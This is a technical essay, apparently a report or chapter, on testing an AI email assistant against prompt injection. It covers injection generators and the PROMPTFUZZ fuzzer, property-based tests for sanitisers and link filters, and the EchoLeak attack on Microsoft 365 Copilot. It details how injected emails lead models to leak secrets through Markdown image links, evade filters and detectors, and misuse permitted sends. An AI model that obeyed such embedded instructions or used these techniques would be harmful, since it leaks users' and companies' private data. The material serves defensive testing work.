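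The count covers only the choices that the developers listed. The table omits hidden markup, even though the sanitiser exists partly to remove it, and adding it as a sixth encoding raises the total to 1,728. A missing row has a larger effect, because the total is multiplied by the number of options in that row. Using ten different employee requests instead of one would turn 1,440 combinations into 14,400. Each combination also covers an unlimited number of texts, since there are endless ways to claim authority. Running all 1,440 would therefore test every combination on the developers' list but not every possible attack. A published taxonomy can supply classes that the developers missed, and AutoPI, a tool for testing prompt injection, works through one such taxonomy.

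### Kinds of generator

**Templates and grammars** are the most direct way to produce the combinations. The generator picks a value for each choice, fills the slots of a prepared text, applies the encoding and inserts the result into the email. A grammar adds recursive rules, so it can nest quoted emails inside one another and place an injection at any depth. These generators are good at finding failures caused by interactions between choices, such as when a sanitiser cleans message bodies but not attachments, and every failing email comes with a description of how it was built. They miss any pretext that isn't in the templates, and a model that resists their stock phrases may still follow the same instruction when it is worded differently.

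A list of 1,440 emails is short enough to run in full, but the order matters if the budget runs out partway. Nested loops in table order would test only the subject line in the first 360 emails, so shuffling the list is a simple precaution. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compared property-based testing tools on programs with planted bugs, shows how strong the effect of order can be. SmallCheck, a tool that lists inputs systematically, solved 17 more bug-finding tasks when the researchers moved each property's tree arguments from first place to last. It solved some of these almost immediately, after reaching the 60-second limit on them with the original order.

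**Character-level mutation** inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters in a seed. It takes little compute and suits tests of the sanitiser and other ordinary code. For example, it might produce an invisible character that is missing from the filter's list, or a lookalike letter that a later step converts back into a normal one. It can't produce a new pretext, and enough random edits turn the seed into noise.

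Some strings that look like noise influence models, but random edits usually don't find them. Yu and colleagues tried GCG, which uses an open model's gradients to build a suffix that pushes the model towards a chosen output. They built suffixes on four small open models and tested them on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Averaged over five runs, the best suffix broke 0.7% of the defences in one task and 3.3% in the other, probably because suffixes fitted to one model transfer poorly to another.

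**Recombination** builds a new email from parts of two seeds, for example the claimed authority from one and the goal from the other. It can find a pairing that works when neither original did. It can only use material already in the pool, and a careless splice may leave the email with two contradictory goals. Storing each seed as labelled parts, with the pretext separate from the goal, avoids this.

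**Rewriting by a language model** produces fluent text and can adapt an injection to its surroundings, such as a supplier's usual style. It can also add new tactics. In one successful lineage that Yu and colleagues traced, the rewriting model had added a description of a programming language and some gibberish, a tactic missing from the seed. But the model may also return a close paraphrase, refuse, or drop the injection task. Because the seed is itself an injection, the model may even follow the seed's instructions, so Yu and colleagues tell it that it need not follow those in the test case. It is safer to have the model write only the pretext and to insert the goal with ordinary code.

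**Multi-turn generators** produce several messages in order. An attacker might write on Monday that the accounts department has a new address, then ask on Thursday for an invoice to be sent to accounts. Neither email would do much harm alone. The generator has to keep track of the conversation so that Thursday's email refers to something the assistant has already read. Hriţcu and colleagues describe a similar library for testing ordinary programs with the Erlang version of QuickCheck, which generates sequences of calls and uses a model of the program's state to avoid calls that cannot succeed.

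With 1,440 possible emails, there are about 2.1 million ordered pairs and almost 3 billion sequences of three, so this kind of generator can only sample them. It misses attacks longer than its limit. It also misses attacks in which the attacker reads the assistant's reply before writing again, unless the generator reads the reply too. Shrinking is more useful than usual here because deleting whole messages quickly shows which ones are necessary for the attack.

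### Validity and bias

Most random text contains no instruction, so a test that uses it passes without challenging the defence. Discarding unsuitable inputs, as Claessen and Hughes first did with unordered lists, is not always practical. Keles and colleagues explain that this method works for simple search trees, works less well for red-black trees, which have stricter rules, and is hopeless for C programs whose behaviour the language standard fully defines. The tester has to bias the generator towards inputs that can expose a fault.

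Hriţcu and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their simplest target is an imaginary computer with seven instructions and a stack, which is a pile of numbers that most instructions take their inputs from. Every number is labeled public or secret. The noninterference test runs two programs that differ only in their secret numbers and checks that they leave the same public results in memory. Two independent random programs would almost never match in all their public parts, so the generator creates one program and then copies it with the secrets changed. A tester who compares two mailboxes can generate the pair the same way.

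They planted six bugs, one at a time, and timed five generators. One bug was an addition rule that labelled every sum public, even when one of the numbers was secret. The simplest generator chose instructions uniformly at random. Its programs ran for an average of 0.47 steps, and 74% stopped because an instruction needed a number from an empty stack. The second generator chose the instructions for pushing a number and for halting more often. The third added short sequences of related instructions, such as pushing a value and an address and then storing the value. The fourth also favoured numbers that were valid addresses. The last ran each program while building it and added only instructions that would not crash.

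| Generator | Planted bugs found, of 6 | Mean time to find the addition bug | Tests discarded | Tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random instructions | 4 | 83 s | 79% | 24,129 |
| Weighted instructions | 4 | 5.3 s | 62% | 11,466 |
| With sensible groups | 6 | 0.56 s | 65% | 8,541 |
| With valid addresses | 6 | 0.03 s | 59% | 7,915 |
| Built by execution | 6 | 0.0009 s | 4% | 3,284 |

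Testing for each bug was limited to five minutes. Building by execution found the addition bug about 96,000 times faster than uniform choice, although it ran only about a seventh as many tests per second. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of how well a campaign finds bugs. For the email assistant, the equivalent of an empty stack is a hostile email that the retriever never picks, so the model never sees it. A generator could build an email in steps and check after each step that the text still reaches the prompt.

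However, a generator that rejects every email the sanitiser alters will never test the sanitiser, and every bias leaves a similar gap. Hriţcu and colleagues found several such gaps when testing a larger machine. Some instructions had strict security checks that usually stopped the program, so the generator that built programs by executing them rarely included those instructions. Choosing them more often, along with using a faster data structure, cut the time to find one bug in the return instruction from 1.3 seconds to 0.02 seconds, but the time to find a bug in the instruction that does nothing rose from 1.6 to 9.9 milliseconds.

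A gap can also hide a fault completely. A later proof that the larger machine satisfied noninterference exposed a serious flaw in the definition of when two stacks look the same to an observer. An error in the stack generator had hidden that flaw throughout testing. In another case, a reasonable-looking restriction on the starting stacks made one version of the test miss a flaw that another version caught. Both cases suggest running at least two generators with different biases, since they are less likely to miss the same faults.

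Making inputs larger doesn't reliably close the gaps. Keles and colleagues found that some bugs in search trees appeared only when two generated values were related in a particular way, and that this relationship became less likely as the trees grew. The same thing could happen in a large mailbox. Suppose the employee asks about one of 50 suppliers, and the generator picks the sender of the hostile email independently. In 49 of 50 tests, the injection would be in an email unrelated to the request. The generator should choose the request and the sender together.

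### Planted bugs as a test of the generator

When a generator finds nothing, either the target is sound or the generator is weak. Planting a bug settles which, because the tester knows there is something to find. Keles and colleagues prefer this test to code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, because tests with higher coverage are not always better at finding bugs. They place each bug by hand and pair it with a property that it violates. In their main experiments, a generator gets ten attempts of up to 60 seconds each and solves the task only if it finds the bug in all ten.

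Requiring success on every attempt changes the results a great deal. In a rerun of the noninterference tests of Hriţcu and colleagues, fuzzers guided by branch coverage solved roughly 30 tasks at least once in ten attempts, but fewer than 10 tasks in all ten. One successful campaign may therefore be a poor guide to what the next will find. In a separate comparison on four Haskell programs, a generator written by hand to produce only valid inputs solved every task, while a generator that a library derived automatically from the data types failed on 43. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (2026) gives task counts for these four programs totaling 167.

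*A Declarative Framework for Hand-Crafted Mutation Analysis and Management* (2026) repeats advice from fuzzing research that planted bugs should be realistic, and that a failure should make clear which bug caused it. The email assistant's developers could plant bugs by making a sanitiser that misses one invisible character, a prompt builder that doesn't escape its own end marker in subject lines, and a permission check that checks only the first recipient. If they activated one bug at a time, they could tell which one caused each failure.

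It is much harder to plant one precise weakness in a language model and know that it is the only one. The developers could instead replace the model with a short program that obeys only one construction class of instructions, such as those that imitate the pipeline's formatting. This would test whether the generator produces that class in a usable form, but not whether the real model resists it.

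Planted bugs have the same weakness as the fixed suite, because somebody has to think of them. Hriţcu and colleagues reduced this problem on the larger machine by systematically removing labels and checks from its rules instead of inventing mistakes. A later proof for a variant of the simple machine provides some outside evidence for their method, since it turned up no bugs that their tests had missed.

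### PROMPTFUZZ, a generator that rewrites its seeds

PROMPTFUZZ, a fuzzer that Yu and colleagues built in 2024, recombines and rewrites human-written injections. They tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo with defences from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to protect their own account and injections to break into other people's. Each defence puts one text before the attacker's input and another after it. The injection had to extract a secret access code in one task and make the model output a fixed phrase that grants access in the other. The oracle checked the output for the code or the phrase.

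For each task, Yu and colleagues sampled 80 seeds, 150 defences to attack and 50 more for practice. The preparation stage uses another copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply all five mutators (expand, shorten, rephrase, combine and write a similar prompt) to every seed. Testing each resulting mutant against all 50 practice defences takes 80 × 5 × 50 = 20,000 queries. The fuzzer then keeps the 50 seeds whose mutants did best, weights each mutator by its success, and stores the 20 best mutants from each mutator as examples.

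The focus stage spends most of the budget. It arranges the seeds and their descendants in a tree and chooses where to go next by a score:

```
score = success rate + √( 2 ln N / n )
```

n is the number of visits to a prompt and N is the number to its parent in the tree. The second term is large for prompts the fuzzer has rarely tried, so the fuzzer may select them even if their success rate is low. The fuzzer picks a mutator by weight, shows the rewriting model three similar mutants that worked before, and tests the result against the 150 defences. It abandons a mutant that can no longer reach half the best success rate so far. Any other mutant that breaks at least one defence joins the pool. Yu and colleagues allowed 150,000 queries per task, at a cost of about $30.

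The next table shows what share of the 150 defences each method broke. The first figure in each cell is for extracting the code, and the second is for forcing the phrase. GPTFuzz is an earlier fuzzer for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Yu and colleagues adapted it to injection and gave it the same number of queries.

| Method | Best single prompt | Best five prompts together | Any prompt tried |
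|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 seeds | 20.7% / 18.0% | 44.0% / 38.7% | 74.7% / 80.0% |
| GPTFuzz, adapted | 35.3% / 52.7% | 62.0% / 77.3% | 80.0% / 94.7% |
| PROMPTFUZZ | 64.9% / 75.3% | 84.0% / 86.0% | 92.9% / 98.5% |

Comparing the fuzzer with the seeds favours the fuzzer, because trying 80 seeds on 150 defences takes only 12,000 queries, so GPTFuzz is the fairer comparison. The figures for the best prompt probably also overstate how well it would do against new defences, because the same 150 defences guided the search. However, some evidence suggests that the prompts transfer. Yu and colleagues adapted six of them and entered them by hand in 20 popular applications built on language models, and one prompt extracted the developer's hidden instructions from 13 of the applications.

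Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the fuzzer one at a time. Without seed ranking, the best prompt for forcing the phrase broke 41% of defences instead of 75%, but the share broken by at least one prompt dropped only from 98.5% to 94.7%. Removing early termination had a similar effect. These refinements mainly helped the fuzzer find a single prompt that works against many defences. A developer testing one defence needs only some prompt that breaks it, so the simpler versions might work almost as well.

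All these success rates come from one model, long out of date, whose only protection was prompt text. The two Tensor Trust tasks had no tools, permission checks or retrieved documents. Later fuzzers such as AgentVigil and VeriGrey target agents that use tools.

### When generated tests add something

The best evidence that PROMPTFUZZ does more than reword its seeds is its success against 68 defences that none of the 80 seeds could break. A fixed suite of those seeds would have passed all 68. Starting from the same kind of human-written prompts, the fuzzer broke an average of 26 of the 38 defences against extracting the code and 29 of the 30 against forcing the phrase. Some of the gain may come from the larger number of attempts, because a sampling model may fail on a later run, but that seems unlikely to explain nearly all of it.

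Generation also helps after the target changes. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,940 examples, about half of them ordinary instructions and the rest meant to teach it which instructions to follow. The best seed then broke fewer than 5% of defences in either task, but a new run of PROMPTFUZZ found a prompt that broke more than 10%, and its prompts together broke more than 40%. Testing with the seeds alone could easily have made the fine-tuning look like a nearly complete fix. They ran this experiment only once because of the cost.

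A related experiment shows that a generator's stored prompts can also become outdated. Yu and colleagues submitted groups of 20 strong prompts to two commercial services that detect injections. At most 5% of the prompts that PROMPTFUZZ had developed against the original model got past either detector, compared with 40% to 90% of those developed against the further-trained model, depending on the task and the service. They suggest that the more robust model pushed the search towards stealthier prompts. If so, a suite generated against an undefended assistant would make a detector look much better than it is. The developers should run the generator again after each significant change, with every defence switched on.

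A generator that varies only the surface of a seed will probably just reword it. A thousand paraphrases of the invoice email, all in the body and all claiming the finance director's authority, still test one combination out of 1,440. They are useful because a model may resist one wording and follow another, and a thousand texts give a better estimate of how often that combination works. But they provide no information about attachments or forwarding rules. Recording the five choices for every email makes such gaps easy to see. If a language model rewrites an email, someone has to check the labels afterwards, since the rewrite may have changed the construction class or removed the goal.

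Failures also need sorting by cause, because forty failing emails may all exploit the same gap in the sanitiser and so count as one fault. The developers can repair the sanitiser, rerun the emails and see how many still fail.

The developers could use the planted bugs to compare the suite directly with the generator. On every faulty version of the assistant, they could run each of the 12 stored emails 120 times and each of the 1,440 combinations once, so that both methods get the same number of runs. Any bug that only the generated emails expose is one the suite would have missed. If there are none, the generator is probably just rewording the suite, or the planted bugs are too easy to find to show a difference between the two.

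## Testing the ordinary code around the model

Running all 1,440 generated emails through the whole assistant is slow because every run needs the model. If a run takes three seconds and each email needs ten runs, the full set takes 12 hours, one run at a time. At a millisecond per email, the sanitiser alone would process the set in under two seconds and cost almost nothing.

Most of the assistant's components are ordinary code of this kind. The same input always gives the same output, so one run shows whether an input breaks a rule, and shrinking is exact. The inputs are also easier to generate than attacks in English, because email addresses, web addresses and Markdown (the notation many assistants use to format their answers) have published rules. A generator can use those rules to produce forms that the developers never use.

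### Five components and their typical defects

The sanitiser should leave no hidden markup in a message. One simple design replaces every "<" with `&lt;`, which looks the same on the page but can't open a tag. The property to test is then that the output never contains "<". A typical defect is making this replacement before normalising the text. Unicode, the standard list of characters, includes variants of many common ones, and normalisation converts these to the plain version. A full-width "＜" therefore survives the replacement and then becomes an ordinary "<". Only a couple of Unicode's roughly 150,000 characters turn into "<" this way, so the generator should favour characters that normalisation changes. When a test fails, shrinking reduces the message to the single character that caused the failure.

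Splitting the prompt builder's output at the markers around the messages should return exactly as many messages as went in. Suppose the closing marker is the word END, and the builder deletes END from every message as a safeguard. If it makes only one pass, it turns the message ENENDD into END by deleting the END inside it. Random English text would almost never contain ENENDD, but a generator that assembles messages from pieces of the marker would produce it quickly.

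Comparing two runs tests the permission filter on retrieval better than checking a single run. Adding mail that the employee may not read should leave the retriever's results unchanged. The generator creates a small company with random employees, shared folders and email threads, then inserts one private message at random. This catches a filter that checks only the first message in a thread and returns the whole thread, including a colleague's private reply. It also catches a retriever that picks the ten best matches from everybody's mail and then removes the forbidden ones. That retriever never shows a forbidden message, but a list of fewer than ten results reveals that colleagues have mail on the subject.

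Suppose the company lets the assistant email any colleague, and the validator for tool arguments accepts any address that ends with "example.com". It will also accept an address at notexample.com, which belongs to somebody else. The property to test is that the domain of every accepted address (everything after the @) is on the company's list. The generator should produce near misses by taking allowed addresses and adding letters before the domain, changing the case, or appending a second address after a comma.

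The permission check may also need to depend on earlier operations. If an employee must approve each message to a new address, the property is that every such message sent matches an approved one in both recipient and content. A single call can't test this, so the generator produces sequences of operations such as drafting, approving, editing, cancelling and sending. The test code keeps its own list of approved messages and checks each sent message against it. Typically, the defect is that the pipeline ties the approval to the draft's number instead of its recipient and content. Hypothesis might first find this in a sequence of 20 operations, and shrinking would reduce it to four: draft a message, approve it, change the recipient, send it.

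### A link filter, worked in full

Before the output renderer turns the model's Markdown into a web page, a filter removes links and images that point outside the company. Images are more dangerous than links because the browser fetches them as soon as the page appears. If an image's address contains a secret, the request delivers that secret to whoever runs the server.

Suppose the developers wrote this filter:

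```python
import re

EXTERNAL = re.compile(r"!?\[[^\]]*\]\(https?://[^)]*\)")

def remove_external(answer):
    return EXTERNAL.sub("(link removed)", answer)
```

Their fixed suite for it has four answers: a link, an image, a link in the middle of a sentence, and two links in one paragraph. All four pass, and all use the common Markdown form, with the address in round brackets straight after the label.

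Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line and refer to it by a label. There are three versions of this, called full, collapsed and shortcut references. A small grammar covers them along with the common inline form, for both links and images:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

URL = "https://example.com/x"                       # stands for any outside address
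labels = st.text("abc", min_size=1, max_size=8)

@st.composite
def links(draw):
    text, ref = draw(labels), draw(labels)
    mark = draw(st.sampled_from(["", "!"]))         # "!" makes it an image
    form = draw(st.sampled_from(["inline", "full", "collapsed", "shortcut"]))
    if form == "inline":
        return f"{mark}[{text}]({URL})"
    if form == "full":
        return f"{mark}[{text}][{ref}]\n\n[{ref}]: {URL}"
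    if form == "collapsed":
        return f"{mark}[{text}][]\n\n[{text}]: {URL}"
    return f"{mark}[{text}]\n\n[{text}]: {URL}"

answers = st.lists(labels | links(), min_size=1, max_size=6).map("\n\n".join)

@given(answers)
def test_no_external_address(answer):
    page = render(remove_external(answer))
    assert not external_addresses(page)
```

Here `render` is the assistant's Markdown renderer, and `external_addresses` parses the rendered page and lists the external addresses in its links and images. The oracle checks the page because that is what the browser acts on. If it searched the Markdown with the filter's own pattern instead, it would miss whatever the filter missed.

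Three of the four forms get past the filter. If the generator chose evenly among them, ten links in a row would all be inline about once in a million times, so the test should fail almost immediately. The first failing answer might be:

```
cab

![ba][cc]

[cc]: https://example.com/x

abba
```

Hypothesis then tries simpler versions. It makes many more attempts than this table shows, and in its own order, but the logic is the same:

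| Change | Result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first and last paragraphs | Still fails | Yes |
| Turn the image into a link | Still fails | Yes |
| Shorten both labels to "a" | Still fails | Yes |
| Use the inline form | Passes | No |

Shrinking should end at:

```
[a][a]

[a]: https://example.com/x
```

Everything in this answer has its simplest value except the form of the link, so the form must be the cause. If the developers extend the pattern to remove full references, the next run should fail on a collapsed reference, and once they fix that, the following run should fail on a shortcut. A better repair is to remove outside addresses from the page after rendering, when all four forms have become the same kind of HTML element. That would also handle forms missing from this grammar, such as HTML tags written directly in the Markdown.

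### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and files, had a defect of this kind. Aim Labs, a security research group, used it in an attack called EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. The attacker sends an employee one email. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions make the model put sensitive information into the address of an image, and the browser fetches the image without a click.

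*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the attack in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the vulnerability's severity as 9.3, or critical, in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the attack had affected no customers.

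The attack had to get past several defences, and component tests would have helped with only some of them:

| Part of Copilot | How the attack got past it | Could a component test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI | No. The classifier judges English, so testers can only estimate how often it misses |
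| Retrieval | A long email had sections on many topics that employees might ask about | No. The email was in the employee's own mailbox |
| Model | The email told it to take the most sensitive item from its context | No |
| Link and image filter | The answer used reference forms | Yes, with the test above |
| Browser's list of allowed image domains | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched any address passed to it | Only with a stricter property |
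| Mention of sources | The email told its reader never to refer to it | Only if ordinary code, not the model, lists the sources |

Whether a test catches this attack depends on how the property is worded. The attack satisfies a rule that the page loads images only from approved domains, because the browser contacts Microsoft's Teams service, which then passes the request on to the attacker. A stricter test would plant a unique string among the internal documents and require that no request from the page contain it, whatever the destination. The developers could also test directly whether each approved service will fetch an address chosen by the caller. Ravia describes finding two that would. The SharePoint one worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, while the Teams one needed no action from the victim.

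The property was foreseeable before EchoLeak. A test would have caught the reference forms only if somebody had included them in the grammar, and the need to include them is easier to see in hindsight. But Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which a model hides private data in a Markdown link. A developer who knew about those cases and had read the rules for Markdown links could have written the test. Fixing the filter would have broken this attack chain, though Ravia reports that Aim Labs found further vulnerabilities outside it.

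Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips reference links and images from incoming external content. This may not be enough, because the model writes the answer and could build a link from a description in ordinary words, so the page that displays the answer still needs its own check.

### Searching an agent's code for dangerous operations

The developers of the email assistant know which functions to test. In a large agent with dozens of tools, finding the functions to test is a separate task, which two research systems automate.

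*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which looks for places where text from a prompt reaches a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database, without a proper check. In one popular open-source agent, Liu and colleagues found a flaw in a document search tool. If the tool's argument contained a certain keyword, the tool passed the part after a colon to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. A user could therefore run code on the server by asking for a document with a suitably chosen name.

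AgentFuzz starts from a dangerous operation and extracts the chains of function calls that lead to it. A language model then uses the class and function names in a chain to write a prompt that should trigger the corresponding feature. After each run, AgentFuzz scores the prompt by what the agent executed, how well the prompt matches the feature, and how close execution came to the dangerous operation. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewrites the request. If the right tool ran but a check stopped it, AgentFuzz finds the part of the prompt that became the tool's argument and edits that part to pass the check.

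Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 widely used open-source agents with web interfaces. They found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents and confirmed that all were exploitable. By publication, 23 had CVE numbers. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that only analyses the code, had about a thirty-third of AgentFuzz's precision, so nearly all of its reports were false alarms.

In these tests the attacker is the agent's own user, so the results don't measure indirect injection. But the faults are in the code, so a hostile email would also exploit them if it led the model to call the same tool with the same argument. A developer who knows about the search tool can test it without a model. A property-based test can call the function directly with generated strings that contain the keyword and check that no part of the argument reaches `eval`. AgentFuzz also finds the function and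 provides evidence that a prompt can reach it.

AgentLens (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of an agent's components and marks each component's known or suspected weaknesses and its defences. It then searches for paths from entry points, such as prompts, uploaded files and tool replies, to critical operations. For each path, a language model writes a test input and a conversation of up to five turns that delivers it during a plausible task. AgentLens runs the conversation with the agent's defences on and checks whether a violation occurred.

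AgentLens derived 70 paths across five coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE numbers, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Several are the kind of validator defect a component test would find. Roo-Code applied patches to files outside its workspace, and MetaGPT read files outside its own. Aider asked the user to confirm before fetching a web address but never checked whether the address was inside the private network. Testing those three functions with generated file paths and internal addresses could probably have found all three defects without a model.

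Lv and colleagues compared the two tools on two agents:

| Agent | AgentFuzz | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 8 |

AgentFuzz extracted 171 call chains from Aider. Lv and colleagues removed those outside Aider's normal workflow or without a meaningful attack surface. AgentFuzz then generated 30 starting prompts, none of which reached a dangerous operation. Single prompts may not suit an agent that works over several turns. The comparison also favours AgentLens because it counts every kind of vulnerability, while AgentFuzz looks for only one kind.

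Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the five agents contain, so the 44 that AgentLens found are little guide to how many it missed. Lv and colleagues therefore also ran it on a version of another agent, OpenClaw, with 20 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms. The language model it uses, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most 2 of the 20 on its own, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised the public records.

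### Tests written by language models

Component tests cost little to run, but somebody has to write the property, the generator and the oracle. A language model can now write much of this. The agent that Maaz and colleagues ran on 100 Python packages cost $5.56 per bug report. In their sample, 56% of the reports were valid, and if that rate holds for the rest, each valid bug cost about $10. Maaz and colleagues would have sent only 32% of the sampled reports to a package's maintainers. Ranking the reports helped a good deal, since 18 of the 21 with the top score were valid. One of the bugs was in a function that splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested whether the chunks could be recombined into the original dictionary, and found that the function kept returning the first chunk.

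Python functions are easy to test because a test can call them directly. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent, now using Claude Opus 5, ten harder programs, including two databases, two compilers, the remote-login program OpenSSH, and vLLM and SGLang, which run language models and serve their answers. For each database, compiler and system program, the researchers wrote a small piece of code that starts the program and returns its output. The agent wrote everything else. Each set of tests then ran for an hour on one processor core without a language model.

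Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest await an answer. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The other 65 were new and spread over all ten programs. Only 24 of the 180 reports were for crashes, hangs or similar errors. The other 156 were for wrong results, which a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would have missed. For example, the text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string when the original text was empty. The agent found this by comparing the function with Python's equivalent. A sanitiser could easily have a similar bug.

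The serving engines are also part of the code around a model, and some of their properties matter for security. One test checked that an answer does not depend on which other requests the engine is handling at the same time. If it does, one customer's text could affect another's answer. Maintainers confirmed 44 of 66 reports across the two engines, but 36 of the 44 were duplicates, so 8 were new.

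Few reports were rejected, in large part because Naziri and colleagues filtered the test failures before reporting them. They had a language model discard false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining candidate themselves. In a separate sample of 30 raw failures from this agent, only 9 were real bugs (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48%). Without this filtering, most reported failures would probably be mistakes in the test.

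Their results also suggest how to prepare a pipeline for such tests. Of the properties the agent used, 78% were stated in documentation and 14% in code. A property copied from the code may repeat the code's mistake, so the assistant's developers should write down who may send what to whom before they ask a model for tests. Components should also expose their decisions. The job scheduler cronie does not show whether it has read a line of its configuration as a setting or as a job, so the agent put the maximum of 1,000 settings before the line and checked for an error. Tests would not need such workarounds if a permission check returned the rule it applied as well as "allowed" or "refused".

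The agent's bug reports are worth keeping along with its tests, because a final test can miss a bug the agent reported. In one session on the machine-learning library PyTorch, the agent reported a failure for a certain kind of call, but its final test no longer generated such calls. A sanitiser test could likewise pass because it no longer generates the inputs that fail. Neither study included an injection defence, but parsers and text functions are similar enough that the method will probably carry over.

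### Misuse of permitted actions

An attack can succeed even when all these tests pass. The rule on recipients let an injection send the payroll file to a supplier whose address the employee had typed. Restricting the tools for each task doesn't help if the employee has asked the assistant to send that supplier documents, because a hostile sentence in the thread only has to add the payroll file to the documents being sent. The sanitiser doesn't remove the sentence because it is visible English, and the retriever may return the file because the employee is allowed to read it.

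The developers could add a rule about which files may leave the company, and test it as thoroughly as the others. But some employees need to send payroll files to an accountant, so for them the rule has to allow the action that the attacker wants.

Six of the 12 published vulnerabilities from AgentLens appear from their descriptions to depend on the model following hostile text in a README file, a code comment, a coding standard or a tool's reply. In two of them, one in Aider and one in MetaGPT, a planted coding standard led the agent to write insecure database queries. A permission check would have allowed this because those agents are meant to write code.

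## Judging failures when the model answers differently each time

A run of the whole assistant is harder to judge than a component test. When an attack misuses permitted actions, the oracle must detect the failure from the run itself, and the same email may not cause a failure on the next run.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely word each time, which reduces the variation between answers but doesn't remove it. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that the output can still change depending on how the server batches requests. According to *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, some models may also choose at random between words with equal scores.

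### What each kind of oracle detects

Suppose a hostile email asks the assistant to forward an unpaid invoice to an outside address. The developers have planted a marker in the invoice, a unique random string that they can search for in outgoing data. Four kinds of oracle would probably judge four possible runs like this:

| What the assistant did | Final state | Log of proposed calls | Planted marker | Model reading the whole run |
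|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded the invoice | Caught | Caught | Caught | Usually caught |
| Tried to forward it while the mail server was down | Missed | Caught | Missed | Usually caught |
| Put the invoice's details, in its own words, into a reply the employee had asked for | Missed | Missed | Missed | Perhaps caught |
| Ignored the request and told the employee about it | Clean | Clean | Clean | Sometimes flagged by mistake |

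A program that reads the final state is the most predictable of the four, and the AgentDojo benchmark relies on such programs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes functions that check after each run whether, for example, an email was sent or money was moved. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) adds that the checks also use the record of tool calls. AgentDojo also runs each injection task on its own, as if a user had asked for it. This is a useful control because if an agent can't forward an invoice when its user asks, its failure to forward one for an attacker isn't evidence of resistance.

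The main gap is an attempted harmful call that fails for some other reason. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's check requires the agent to complete the injection task with the right arguments. A transfer to the wrong account therefore counts as a resisted attack, even though the agent tried to do what the attacker wanted. The paper also gives a relaxed score that counts such attempts. The email assistant's developers should record both results, because a model that mistypes the attacker's address in one run may type it correctly in another.

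The final state can also be clean because the agent did nothing. In the same paper's trials of Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default prompt, no attack succeeded, but the agent often put off payments whose details were vague. The researchers then told the agent in the prompt that it had enough information to act, so that its hesitation would not hide its response to the injection.

Some test cases are also faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an AgentDojo example in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the injected text replaces the bill's contents. The agent can't complete the user's task, so a defence that ignored the injection perfectly would still lose marks for utility. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also calls the checkers coarse, because four of the five benchmarks it reviews rely mainly on yes-or-no string matching in the environment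 or the function calls. Such matching led AgentDojo, for example, to count an attack as successful when an agent merely quoted the injected hotel reviews.

A planted marker of sixteen random characters will almost never appear by chance, so finding it in outgoing data is strong evidence of a leak. The search should cover web requests and tool arguments as well as mail, but not the employee's own screen, where the invoice may properly appear. The search misses text that the model has paraphrased, encoded or split between messages. It also misses attacks that leak nothing at the time, such as creating a forwarding rule.

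*ASEval* uses an action-based oracle, which reads the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, every tool call and its result, and the final reply. In one of its cases, an oracle that read only the final reply would have missed the failure, because the agent said only that it had submitted some diagnostics, while its tool calls had sent encoded credentials to an outside server.

The action-based oracle is a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, with written criteria for each kind of harm. Its verdict is triggered, refused, evasive or clarifying. Partial engagement that stops short of the harmful action counts as evasive, so the attack success rate can also leave out attempts here. The oracle also gives each run a general security score from 1 to 5. Of the cases in which the targeted harm never occurred in three runs, 14% still scored below 4 because the agent had done something else unsafe. A program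 that checks only for the planned injection task would miss those cases.

### How often language-model judges are wrong

Three validation studies give enough detail to count a judge's errors separately. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), the judge decided whether a coding agent had warned its user about malicious behaviour. In *PISmith* (2026), it decided whether a model's response fulfilled the injection task. The denominators for *ASEval* can be calculated from its published precision and recall.

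| Study | Runs labelled by people | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ASEval* | 200 | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| *Beyond the Payload* | 192 | 3 of 172 (1.7%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| *PISmith* | 200 | 4 | 0 |

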